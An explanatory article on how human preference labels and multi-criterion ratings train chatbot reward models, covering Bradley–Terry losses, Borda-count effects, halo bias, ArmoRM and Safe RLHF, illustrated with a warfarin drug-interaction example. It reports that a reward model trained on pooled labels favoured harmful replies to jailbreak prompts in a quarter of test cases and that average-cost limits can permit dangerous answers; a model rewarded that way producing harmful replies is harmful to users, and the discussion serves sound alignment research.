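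Expertise should matter most for correctness in specialist subjects, for safety, and for professional skills such as noticing that a kind-sounding reply brushes someone off. The evidence is strongest for professional skills. The argument for correctness relies more on common sense, because none of these comparisons checked both experts' and crowdworkers' labels against established answers. Crowdworkers seem good enough at judging fluency, relevance and warmth, and users are the best source on whether a reply felt helpful to them.

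Several experts should rate each reply for safety, and developers should keep each expert's ratings. Clinicians disagree about safety often enough that a chatbot trained on ratings from one psychiatrist per reply would learn that psychiatrist's view of what is safe. For the warfarin pair, a pharmacist could rate safety and correctness while a crowdworker rated clarity.

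## What is lost when several criteria become one label?

Whoever rates the warfarin replies, a standard reward model learns only which reply won. Suppose two annotators agree on every score. On clarity, safety and contextual awareness they give Reply A 5, 2 and 1, and they give Reply B 3, 5 and 5. One annotator cares mostly about clarity, and the other cares about all three criteria equally:

| Weight on clarity, safety, contextual awareness | Reply A | Reply B | Label |
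|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 3.95 | 3.60 | A |
| 1/3 each | 2.67 | 4.33 | B |

The annotators chose opposite labels although they saw the same strengths and weaknesses. If clarity has a weight of $w$ and the other two criteria share the rest equally, Reply A scores $1.5 + 3.5w$ and Reply B scores $5 - 2w$, so Reply A wins whenever $w$ is above about 0.64. Someone who already knows the scores can therefore use a label of A to narrow down the weight, but not to determine it exactly. Someone who doesn't know the scores can't do even that.

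A developer who has only the label doesn't know the scores or weights behind it. An annotator who weighs everything equally but has forgotten the warfarin might score A 5, 4 and 4 and B 3, 4 and 4, and would also choose A. Recording the strength of the preference helps a little, since A wins by only 0.35 in the first row and B wins by 1.67 in the second, but it doesn't show which criterion decided the choice.

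### Same ratings, different winners

Real annotators sometimes behave like this pair. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven people compare replies overall and on two or three separate qualities. In 21 cases that had divided LLM judges, two annotators agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time and on the separate qualities 92.8% of the time. One user had asked why the second batch of pancakes browns faster. All seven annotators said the one-sentence reply was more concise and the three-paragraph reply explained more, but two preferred the short reply and five the long one.

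Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern among LLM judges, which compared 50,013 pairs of replies on 87 qualities. They estimated how much each quality counted towards each judge's choices. The judges differed even when all the weights were fitted to one shared set of ratings. For example, correctness counted less than empathy for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and less than following instructions for Gemma 4 31B.

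The 92.8% figure probably overstates agreement. Cao and colleagues chose the human cases because their differences were easy to see, and judges can agree more easily on which reply is shorter than on which is safer. Among LLM judges that chose different winners, agreement was 91.5% on harmfulness but only 64.2% on factual accuracy. These percentages also exclude every comparison in which a judge saw no clear difference or changed its answer when the order of the replies was swapped. With "no clear difference" counted as an answer, kappa was lower for the separate qualities (0.43) than for the overall choice (0.49). Different weights explain some disagreements, but judges also differ in how they assess the replies on each quality.

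### A majority that goes round in a circle

With two replies, one label can hide a close vote. With three, the votes may not fit any ranking at all. The warfarin conversation has only two replies, so take three drafts of a reply to another question:

| Criterion | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Safety | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Contextual awareness | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Three annotators agree on these scores, but each puts a different criterion first. Draft 1 beats Draft 2 by two votes to one because it is better on clarity and contextual awareness. Draft 2 beats Draft 3 on clarity and safety, and Draft 3 beats Draft 1 on safety and contextual awareness. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

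If two-thirds of the votes favor draft A over B, two-thirds favor B over C, and two-thirds favor C over A, no set of three scores can reproduce all three majorities. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all the votes with equal weight gives the drafts identical scores, so it predicts a 50% chance for each draft in every comparison, instead of two-thirds for the one that won.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, a reward model can match the majority on every pair of replies only when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. In their simulation with three replies, about 6% of possible mixtures of rankings produced a cycle. The probability of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of replies grows.

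The second result depends on annotators drawing their rankings partly at random, with no reply overwhelmingly better than the rest. Cycles are probably rarer in practice, since many replies are bad for reasons everyone accepts. A cycle among mediocre replies also does little harm if another reply beats them all, as happens in one of Liu and colleagues' examples. Most preference datasets couldn't reveal a cycle anyway. A cycle needs at least three replies, and HelpSteer3, for example, has only two per conversation.

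### What training does with mixed votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when annotators judge by different standards. They call anything that affects a judgement but never reaches the model *hidden context*. The annotator's identity is one example, and the criterion they had in mind is another. They proved that standard Bradley–Terry training then ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. For $n$ replies, it amounts to ranking them by

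$$\text{average win rate of } a = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank replies by their actual average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

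The warfarin conversation could also have a Reply C that takes the drug into account but rambles for a page and makes the warning hard to find. Three of five annotators put clarity first and rank the replies A, B, C. The other two put safety first and rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
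| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Reply B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda counts, which can fail to select an option that wins every head-to-head contest. The outcome is welcome here because A is dangerous, but B wins only because the pool includes C, a rambling reply. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the higher score.

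Annotators can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If the three who put clarity first pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win.

A Borda count doesn't measure how much a reply matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. The majority would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant has a value of −1 for 80% of users and 50 for the other 20%. The average value is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2, but a reply that mentions the grant loses 80% of the comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

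Safety is often a minority priority of this kind. Most people who ask about ibuprofen don't take warfarin and may find a warning about combining the two tiresome. For someone who does take warfarin, a reply without the warning could lead to a serious bleed. That reply and one that someone else finds slightly annoying can both be ranked last, so the ranking doesn't show the difference in severity.

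Training the chatbot then enlarges the majority's advantage. If 70% of annotators choose A and 30% choose B, the Bradley–Terry scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the penalty $\beta$ is 0.1 and both replies were equally likely before training, the chatbot that best satisfies the training objective produces A about 4,800 times as often as B. Liu and colleagues point out that a fully optimised chatbot with a small penalty tends to collapse to a single reply.

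Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that taking intensity into account could let a few people with extreme preferences dominate. They also show that training ranks replies by their average value when annotators' differences act like the same random noise on every reply. But they prove that, in general, no algorithm can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. To recover it reliably, developers would have to collect more than which reply each annotator preferred.

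### Pooling two criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what pooling does to a reward model, using Anthropic's 2022 data. Annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other. The researchers trained a reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

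| Labels used in training | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Chose the more helpful reply to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A model trained on the pooled labels scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of cases. A model trained only on harmlessness labels almost never did, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpfulness. A single score requires some compromise between the criteria. However, Anthropic had recorded which criterion each label was based on, and discarding that information was an avoidable mistake. These were small experiments with early models, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots.

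### Reward models and divided annotators

A single score would lose less if annotators split mainly because some of them had made mistakes. The reasons that Zhang and colleagues identified in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggest otherwise. A divided pair could have more than one:

| Reason for the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
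| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common reason in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies are 356 and 53 words long. Neither is a mistake, because the right length depends on the person asking.

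Zhang and colleagues then checked whether reward models score such pairs as close calls. They trained one model on merged HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores, which range from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite replies, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. The gap for divided pairs was therefore much closer to the gap for clear wins than to the gap for ties.

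The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses didn't reveal whether annotators disagreed about the pair. If smaller gaps indicated disagreement, a randomly chosen divided pair would usually have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair. For the ordinary reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested, this happened only 40–49% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't help, because it also made the Bradley–Terry models less confident about pairs on which everyone agreed.

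LLM judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often when annotators were divided (74% of pairs) as when they agreed on a winner (73%). This can penalise a cautious chatbot. In six examples from the WildBench benchmark, one chatbot responded to an ambiguous request by asking what the user meant, and it lost five times. A chatbot that asks "Are you still taking warfarin?" could lose in the same way. Six examples are very few, though, and the judges date from 2024.

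### Which traits win

Labels from thousands of pairs reveal something about what annotators reward if someone later describes the replies. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) used a language model to decide which reply in each pair had more of a given trait, such as confidence or politeness, and compared the model's answers with people's choices. The paper's measure, *strength*, is kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which the replies differ on the trait. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that people tended to choose the reply with more of the trait.

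In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, these traits stood out:

| More common in winning replies | Strength | More common in losing replies | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 0.17 | Conciseness | −0.09 |
| Length | 0.16 | Avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Factual correctness | 0.11 | Admitting limits or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| Examples | 0.10 | Refusing to answer | −0.05 |
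| Confidence | 0.10 | Ending with a question | −0.03 |

A trait's strength depends on both how consistently people prefer it and how often the two replies differ in it, so a higher strength for headings than for accuracy doesn't show that users care more about headings. If people nearly always chose the more accurate reply (a kappa of 0.8) but only 10% of pairs differed in accuracy, the strength would be 0.08. If people mildly preferred headings (a kappa of 0.2) and 80% of pairs differed in headings, the strength would be 0.16. The table shows which traits usually go with winning, which are also the traits a reward model has the most opportunities to learn.

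Annotators' preferences also differ between datasets. In MultiPref, length had a strength of at least 0.30 for every group of annotators, though experts favoured it less than crowdworkers did. PRISM resembled Chatbot Arena on length, confidence and correctness, but its participants favoured more polite and less casual replies, perhaps because PRISM focuses on controversial topics. Findeis and colleagues note that annotators may not have meant to reward any of these traits. For example, longer replies may win because they are more complete.

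### Confidence and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well overall scores reflect particular faults. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, by their own standards. Another group marked whether each text had any of ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of the time.

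Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but these occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts. The result for harm is therefore very weak evidence about whether the crowdworkers cared about it.

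Crowdworkers may have penalized factual errors only slightly because they didn't mind them or because they didn't notice them. A second experiment supports the latter explanation. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts had more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

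Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Some of that correlation may reflect real differences in quality, because a model told to sound unsure can become less useful. The researchers' own checks also weren't fully independent. These caveats account less easily for the mismatch on factual errors, which affects more than the overall label. The crowdworkers who missed the errors had been asked specifically about factual accuracy, so a separate accuracy rating wouldn't have solved the problem unless someone also checked the facts.

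### The halo effect

Separate ratings are useful only if annotators can judge each criterion independently. The *halo effect* is the tendency of an overall impression to influence judgements of individual qualities. Psychologists have studied it since 1920, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). An annotator impressed by Reply A's clear writing might give it 4 for safety and 3 for contextual awareness, instead of 2 and 1. Even with equal weights, Reply B's lead would shrink from 1.67 points to 0.33.

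Hosking and colleagues found a halo effect, in which a flaw on one criterion can lower ratings on others. They showed crowdworkers some requests paired with texts that the same model had written for completely different ones. The mismatch makes a text irrelevant, but it doesn't make its facts false or cause it to contradict itself. Crowdworkers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched texts, though their ratings for repetition and formatting didn't get worse.

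Most evidence for halo effects is weaker because it relies on correlations. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) reports that crowdworkers' scores varied less when they rated several criteria at once, which suggests a halo. Early LLM judges could show a much stronger halo. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), coherence and consistency scores for the SummEval news summaries had a correlation of 0.315 when people gave them and 0.979 when GPT-4 scored all the criteria at once. In *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024), GPT-3.5's scores for different criteria nearly always had correlations of at least 0.8, but OpenAI's o1 distinguished more between the criteria, as teachers did.

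Ratings on different criteria can correlate highly without a halo effect, because good replies often do several things well and some criteria overlap by definition, as in Daily-MTD. But a halo effect can also make ratings of unrelated criteria correlate. Suppose clarity and safety are unrelated, and annotators add the same general impression to both ratings. If that impression varies as much as each real quality does, the ratings will have a correlation of 0.5.

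A high correlation does not make the separate ratings redundant either. Clarity and safety ratings could favor the same response in 95% of pairs and different responses in the other 5%, which would include the warfarin pair. Researchers can learn more by changing one quality while holding the others fixed, as Hosking and colleagues did with the misplaced texts. They can also ask different people to rate different criteria, or have annotators finish one criterion before starting the next. The main results in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) come from LLM judges that assessed one criterion at a time, partly to avoid halo effects.

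### The case for one label

One good argument for a single label is that it is cheaper to collect. A HelpSteer3 annotator gives ten ratings before choosing a winner, and rating the criteria separately to avoid a halo effect would require more passes over the same conversation. When one person does all the ratings, the extra cost is smaller because they have to read the conversation anyway, and reading may take most of the time if the conversation is long.

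Whether an overall label is more reliable than a separate criterion depends on the criterion. HelpSteer2 annotators agreed about as closely on correctness as on overall helpfulness, but much less on coherence or complexity. Beikzadeh and colleagues' clinicians agreed poorly on everything, and even less on the overall choice than on safety. Dropping a criterion may be sensible if annotators hardly agree on it, because it adds mostly noise, but that doesn't justify dropping every criterion.

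The best argument for an overall judgement is that people respond to things they can't list. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts with records of their reception, such as upvotes, prizes and citations. They trained some models on the texts and others only on the texts' scores against long lists of criteria. Algorithms had proposed the criteria, and language models had done the scoring. In creative writing and academic peer review, the models trained on scores missed 34–39% of the preference that the models trained on texts could predict.

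This affected which text ranked highest. When the two approaches disagreed about which academic papers were likely to be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. For Reddit stories, it was right 1.5 times as often. Spangher and colleagues also found that emphasizing listed criteria more made a model lose more of the unlisted preference. Two annotators who examined texts that the lists had undervalued often pointed to clear writing, surprise or novelty. People could name these qualities but found them hard to specify further, which may be why HelpSteer3 uses so many tick-boxes to define clarity.

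*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) reports that, in its real-world datasets, much of the variation in evaluators' overall judgements couldn't be explained by any function of their scores on the criteria. It also shows that assuming fixed weights can produce wrong rankings. Weighted sums like the ones for the warfarin replies are therefore a simplification. An annotator might instead reject every reply with a safety score below 3, however clear it is.

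These findings are a good reason to keep the overall label, but they don't justify collecting it alone. HelpSteer3 and MultiPref record both the criteria and an overall judgement, whereas Spangher and colleagues tested criteria as a replacement for the overall judgement. Their texts were also written by people, and upvotes and citations measure popularity. A model that predicts popularity well may be what a developer wants for short stories, but the user's choice is a weaker guide for medical questions, where a developer would still need a separate safety rating.

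## How can a reward model learn from several criteria?

Developers who have separate ratings as well as an overall label can use them in several ways. The designs need different data, and they leave the trade-off between criteria to different people:

| Design | Training data | Who sets the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| One score | Preference pairs with an overall label | Annotators, when they pick a winner |
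| One score per criterion | Ratings of individual replies | The developer, who chooses weights |
| Weights that depend on the conversation | Ratings and preference pairs | Annotators again, because the weights come from their overall labels |
| Separate models for helpfulness and harm | Separate labels for each | The developer, who sets a limit on harm |

To compare them, suppose five annotators again score Reply A 5, 2 and 1 for clarity, safety and contextual awareness, and Reply B 3, 5 and 5. Three care mostly about clarity and call A slightly better. The other two weigh the criteria equally and call B much better.

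### One score from overall labels

The plain Bradley–Terry loss uses only the winner of each vote, so a reward model trained on these five votes puts A ahead by log(3/2), or about 0.41, however strongly the other two annotators felt.

With HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues tested two losses that also use the strength of a preference. Let $m$ be that strength, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and let $\Delta$ be the winner's score minus the loser's:

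$$\text{margin loss} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad\quad \text{scaled loss} = -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss stays high until the winner leads by more than $m$. The scaled loss, introduced by Wang and colleagues, has much the same effect as showing the model a strong preference several times. Suppose a half-trained model scores B one point above A, and B is labelled much better. The plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. Once B leads by four points, the first two are near zero (0.02 and 0.05), but the margin loss is still 0.31 and keeps pushing the scores apart.

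The choice of loss can change the winner. If a developer trains on each of the five votes separately, the scores settle here:

| Loss | Reply with the higher score | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | 0.41 |
| Margin | A | 0.40 |
| Scaled | B | 0.69 |

The scaled loss counts the three mild votes for A as 3 and the two strong votes for B as 6. Under the margin loss, no single vote can affect the scores much more than another, so the three votes for A still outweigh the two for B. NVIDIA's own procedure would discard the two strong votes as outliers before training.

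*ResponseRank* infers how strong annotators' preferences are from how long they took to choose, which saves the effort of asking them. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the method trains the model to give faster comparisons bigger score gaps. It ranks each annotator's comparisons by speed separately, since some people are slow at everything. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of the plain loss with 61–83% of the data. But the simulated annotators were built to decide faster when their preference was stronger, so real ones may provide a weaker signal.

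### One score per criterion

A reward model can also put out several numbers. Developers keep the language model, which turns the conversation and reply into a long list of numbers $f(x,y)$, and add a final layer $W$ with one output per criterion. Training minimises the squared distance between those outputs and the annotators' ratings $\mathbf{r}$:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert W^\top f(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \rVert^2$$

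If the model predicts 4, 3 and 3 for Reply A, and the true ratings are 5, 2 and 1, the loss is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Contextual awareness contributes most of the loss, so its prediction will get the largest correction. This kind of training, called regression, doesn't need pairs of replies because each rated reply is a training example.

To rank replies, the developer still has to combine the model's outputs into one number, usually with a weighted sum. All five annotators gave the same ratings, so a well-trained model would reproduce those ratings, and the annotators' disagreement about weights would not affect its outputs. The ranking would then depend on the developer's weights, with B ahead unless clarity gets more than about 0.64 of the total. Anyone who dislikes the result can change the weights without collecting new labels or retraining the model.

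The scores can also be interpreted on their own. In HelpSteer2, 4 means a perfectly helpful reply and 0 a useless one, so a developer can discard every reply below 3. Bradley–Terry scores have no such scale. NVIDIA's best Bradley–Terry model gave the replies in one benchmark scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a score of −10 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another reply to the same prompt.

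### Ratings against preferences, on the same replies

Until late 2024, nobody knew which approach worked better, because public datasets had either ratings or preferences but not both. HelpSteer2-Preference supplied both for the same replies. Wang and colleagues trained all their reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in chat, safety and reasoning. Each task has a better and a worse reply, and a reward model passes if it scores the better one higher.

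| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five criteria | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

Training on four criteria in addition to helpfulness made the model slightly worse, by 0.6 points. Wang and colleagues point out that a model with one output has no conflicting objectives and needs no weighted sum. But the difference is small, and the five-criterion model did better on the hardest chat tasks (85.5 against 84.2), so the result is weak evidence that extra criteria do harm and better evidence that they didn't help much. Helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is also close to an overall judgement, so it is a poor example of a narrow criterion.

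The combined method learns from helpfulness ratings first and overall preferences second, and ignores the ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Preference strength was important here too. When training started from the same helpfulness model, the plain and margin losses brought no improvement, while the scaled loss added 0.7 points. Moving the model's weights further in the direction they had shifted during the second stage added the last 0.4 points.

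Training models to write the annotators' justification before naming a winner didn't help. These models scored 88.1, while a version trained to name only the winner scored 90.0.

### Why RewardBench stopped being useful

With a score of 94.1, NVIDIA's model ranked first among more than 140 in October 2024. By the following year, the best models exceeded 95%, which left little room to tell them apart. In some tasks, a reward model could also choose correctly by looking at the layout. Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer3 paper that the correct solutions to the mathematics problems put the answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it after a heading.

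GPT-4 supplied the correct answers for some of RewardBench's hard chat tasks, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. NVIDIA's closest rival was Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, whose training data included such judgements. NVIDIA's model scored within 2.2 points of Skywork's wherever people had supplied the answers, but was 11 to 19 points behind on the tasks with GPT-4's answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) acknowledges both the benchmark's near-saturation and its bias towards GPT-4, but uses it because it is still popular.

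The clearest sign of trouble is that NVIDIA's model, which scored 94.1 on the older test, scored only 70.7 on RM-Bench, a newer test of similar skills. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, it scored 48.0, slightly worse than guessing.

### Weights that depend on the conversation

A single set of weights doesn't suit every conversation. Safety should count for much more when somebody asks about ibuprofen than when they want help with long division. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different team from NVIDIA's, built ArmoRM, a reward model that chooses the weights for each conversation (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*).

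ArmoRM starts from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and leaves it unchanged. A regression layer on top predicts 19 criteria, drawn from eight datasets. Most of these scores turned out to rise with length, so the developers subtracted just enough of the verbosity score $r_v$ from each one to remove the correlation. Then a small network, the *gate*, reads the conversation but not the reply, and puts out 19 weights $g_i(x)$, none negative, that add up to 1:

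$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_v(x,y)\big)$$

The gate learns its weights from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so annotators' overall choices still decide the trade-off, but separately for each kind of conversation. For the warfarin pair, a gate limited to our three criteria would have to keep the weight on clarity below 0.64. It could learn to do that if annotators had usually put safety first in conversations about medicines. If they had usually picked the shorter answer, it would learn that preference instead.

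On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on and 89.3 for an NVIDIA model over 40 times its size. These totals include an extra category, so they aren't comparable with the 94.1. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the changing weights, because ArmoRM also learned from a lot of additional data and the published results don't include a version with fixed weights.

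A learned gate is also harder to inspect than a fixed sum. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) returns to a plain average of five criteria, so each contributes a fifth of its score to the total. A developer can see at once why a reply scored well, but can't give safety more weight when the topic is medicine.

Another approach is to tell the reward model in words which criterion has priority. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give the reward model the conversation along with what they call a *context*, which is extra text such as a criterion, a description of the situation or a profile of the user. For example, the model should score Reply B higher when the context is "judge by safety" and Reply A higher when it is "judge by clarity".

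They show that the model's error on a pair can be no larger than the sum of two parts. Write $\Delta_c$ for the true difference in value between the replies in the real context $c$, $\hat\Delta_c$ for the model's estimate of it, and $\hat c$ for the context the model assumes. Then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first part is the error a model makes even when it knows the context, and the second is the error from guessing the context wrongly. If a model judges well once it knows what matters, developers may get more for their money by asking people to write down what matters than to rank more replies.

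To test whether models judge well in that situation, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which the context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion calls for nutritional and historical facts, and the other for the effect on the food industry. Without the criterion, a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the right reply 51.0% of the time, which is about chance, as it should be. With the criterion, it was right 86.7% of the time, and after training on such examples, 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo was told to avoid ambiguous cases, so the test is fairly easy. The trained model scored 78.7% on a separate set of contexts from another team.

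### A limit on harm

In every design described so far, enough clarity can make up for a lack of safety. Some developers would rather make a chatbot as helpful as possible, provided it does no harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turns that rule into a training method with two separate models, one for helpfulness and one for harm.

They collected the labels separately too. Crowdworkers first marked each reply safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, ignoring the other criterion each time. A refusal to explain how to become a serial killer would rank low for helpfulness and high for harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness choices and 66.5% of the safety choices, but on only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers checked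 a tenth of the work and approved over 90% of the separate labels but under 80% of the overall ones. Some of the apparent noise in overall labels may therefore come from annotators resolving conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness in different ways.

The helpfulness model uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The harm model, which Dai and colleagues call a *cost model*, has two extra terms. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful reply of a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for a reply labelled unsafe and −1 for a safe one:

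$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

The first term ranks the replies. The other two set the zero point, so that unsafe replies get a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below it. A limit on harm needs this zero point as a reference. If Reply A has a cost of 1 and Reply B a cost of −2, the loss is 0.05 + 0.31 + 0.13 = 0.49.

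The chatbot should then earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost of every reply at or below zero. Guaranteeing that for every possible reply is impractical, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The developer sets $d$, and a higher value makes the limit stricter. Training turns the constraint into a penalty with a *multiplier* $\lambda$, so that the chatbot at any moment is maximising $R - \lambda C$. That is another weighted sum, but its weight moves. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to images, gives the rule explicitly, with $\alpha$ for the size of each step and $J_C$ for the average cost plus $d$:

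$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

While the chatbot exceeds the harm limit, $J_C$ is positive and $\lambda$ grows. Once the chatbot is safe enough, $\lambda$ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) shows that the training code also divides the total by $1+\lambda$, so harm has three-quarters of the influence when $\lambda$ is 3.

For the warfarin pair, suppose annotators who ignore harm find the short reply, A, more helpful, and the helpfulness model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. With the costs above, A scores $2 - \lambda$ and B scores $1 + 2\lambda$, so B scores higher when $\lambda$ is greater than 1/3.

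However, a limit on average cost can allow harmful replies, because very safe replies offset them. If this were the only conversation and $d$ were 0, a chatbot that gave Reply A with probability $p$ would have an average cost of $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$. That meets the limit for any $p$ up to 2/3, and since A earns more reward, the best permitted chatbot would give the dangerous answer two times out of three. Raising $d$ to 1 lowers that share to a third, and raising it to 2 lowers it to zero. A limit on the cost of every reply would rule out A even with $d$ at 0.

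Later methods have replaced the plain average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists HC-RLHF (2025), which requires a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the chatbot writes, without changing the chatbot itself.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights for harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate ones improved the chatbot less than the moving multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds of the project classified only 86% of replies correctly as safe or unsafe and ordered only 70% of pairs correctly. All the conversations had a single turn, so the study did not test whether a cost model can detect that a reply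 is harmful only because of something the user said in an earlier turn.

### Training on both kinds of label at once

Overall labels are far more plentiful than criterion ratings, so it makes sense to train one model on both. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts two final layers on the same language model. One learns from preference pairs and gives a single score, while the other learns from ratings and gives a score for each criterion. The total loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus the squared error, and the pairs and the rated replies can come from different datasets. Because the two layers share the rest of the model, training on the ratings can also improve the single score.

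Training on both 40,000 preference pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings raised the RewardBench result for a 2-billion-parameter model's single score from 64.2 to 71.0, mostly because of the safety tasks (66.2 to 81.1). The criterion scores improved even more. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings alone, the average of the five criterion scores got 66.0 on RewardBench and 52.0 on RM-Bench, where guessing gets 50. Adding the preference pairs raised these results to 79.9 and 64.4.

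These gains may have come simply from training the joint model on more data. Zhang and colleagues compared it with one model trained only on the pairs and another trained only on the ratings. A fairer baseline would have been a single-score model trained on all the data, with the HelpSteer2 ratings converted into overall preferences.

They also prove, under certain assumptions, that a high single score guarantees a minimum for the average of the criterion scores. But the average can be fairly high even when one criterion scores very low. A reply with 5 for clarity, 5 for contextual awareness and 1 for safety still averages 3.67.

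### Scores for each sentence

A label for the whole reply rewards Reply B's padding along with its warning. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by scoring every sentence on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. GPT-4o gave the scores, from 0 to 4, using a separate prompt for each criterion so that one wouldn't influence another. The replies came from HelpSteer2, but no people took part in the scoring.

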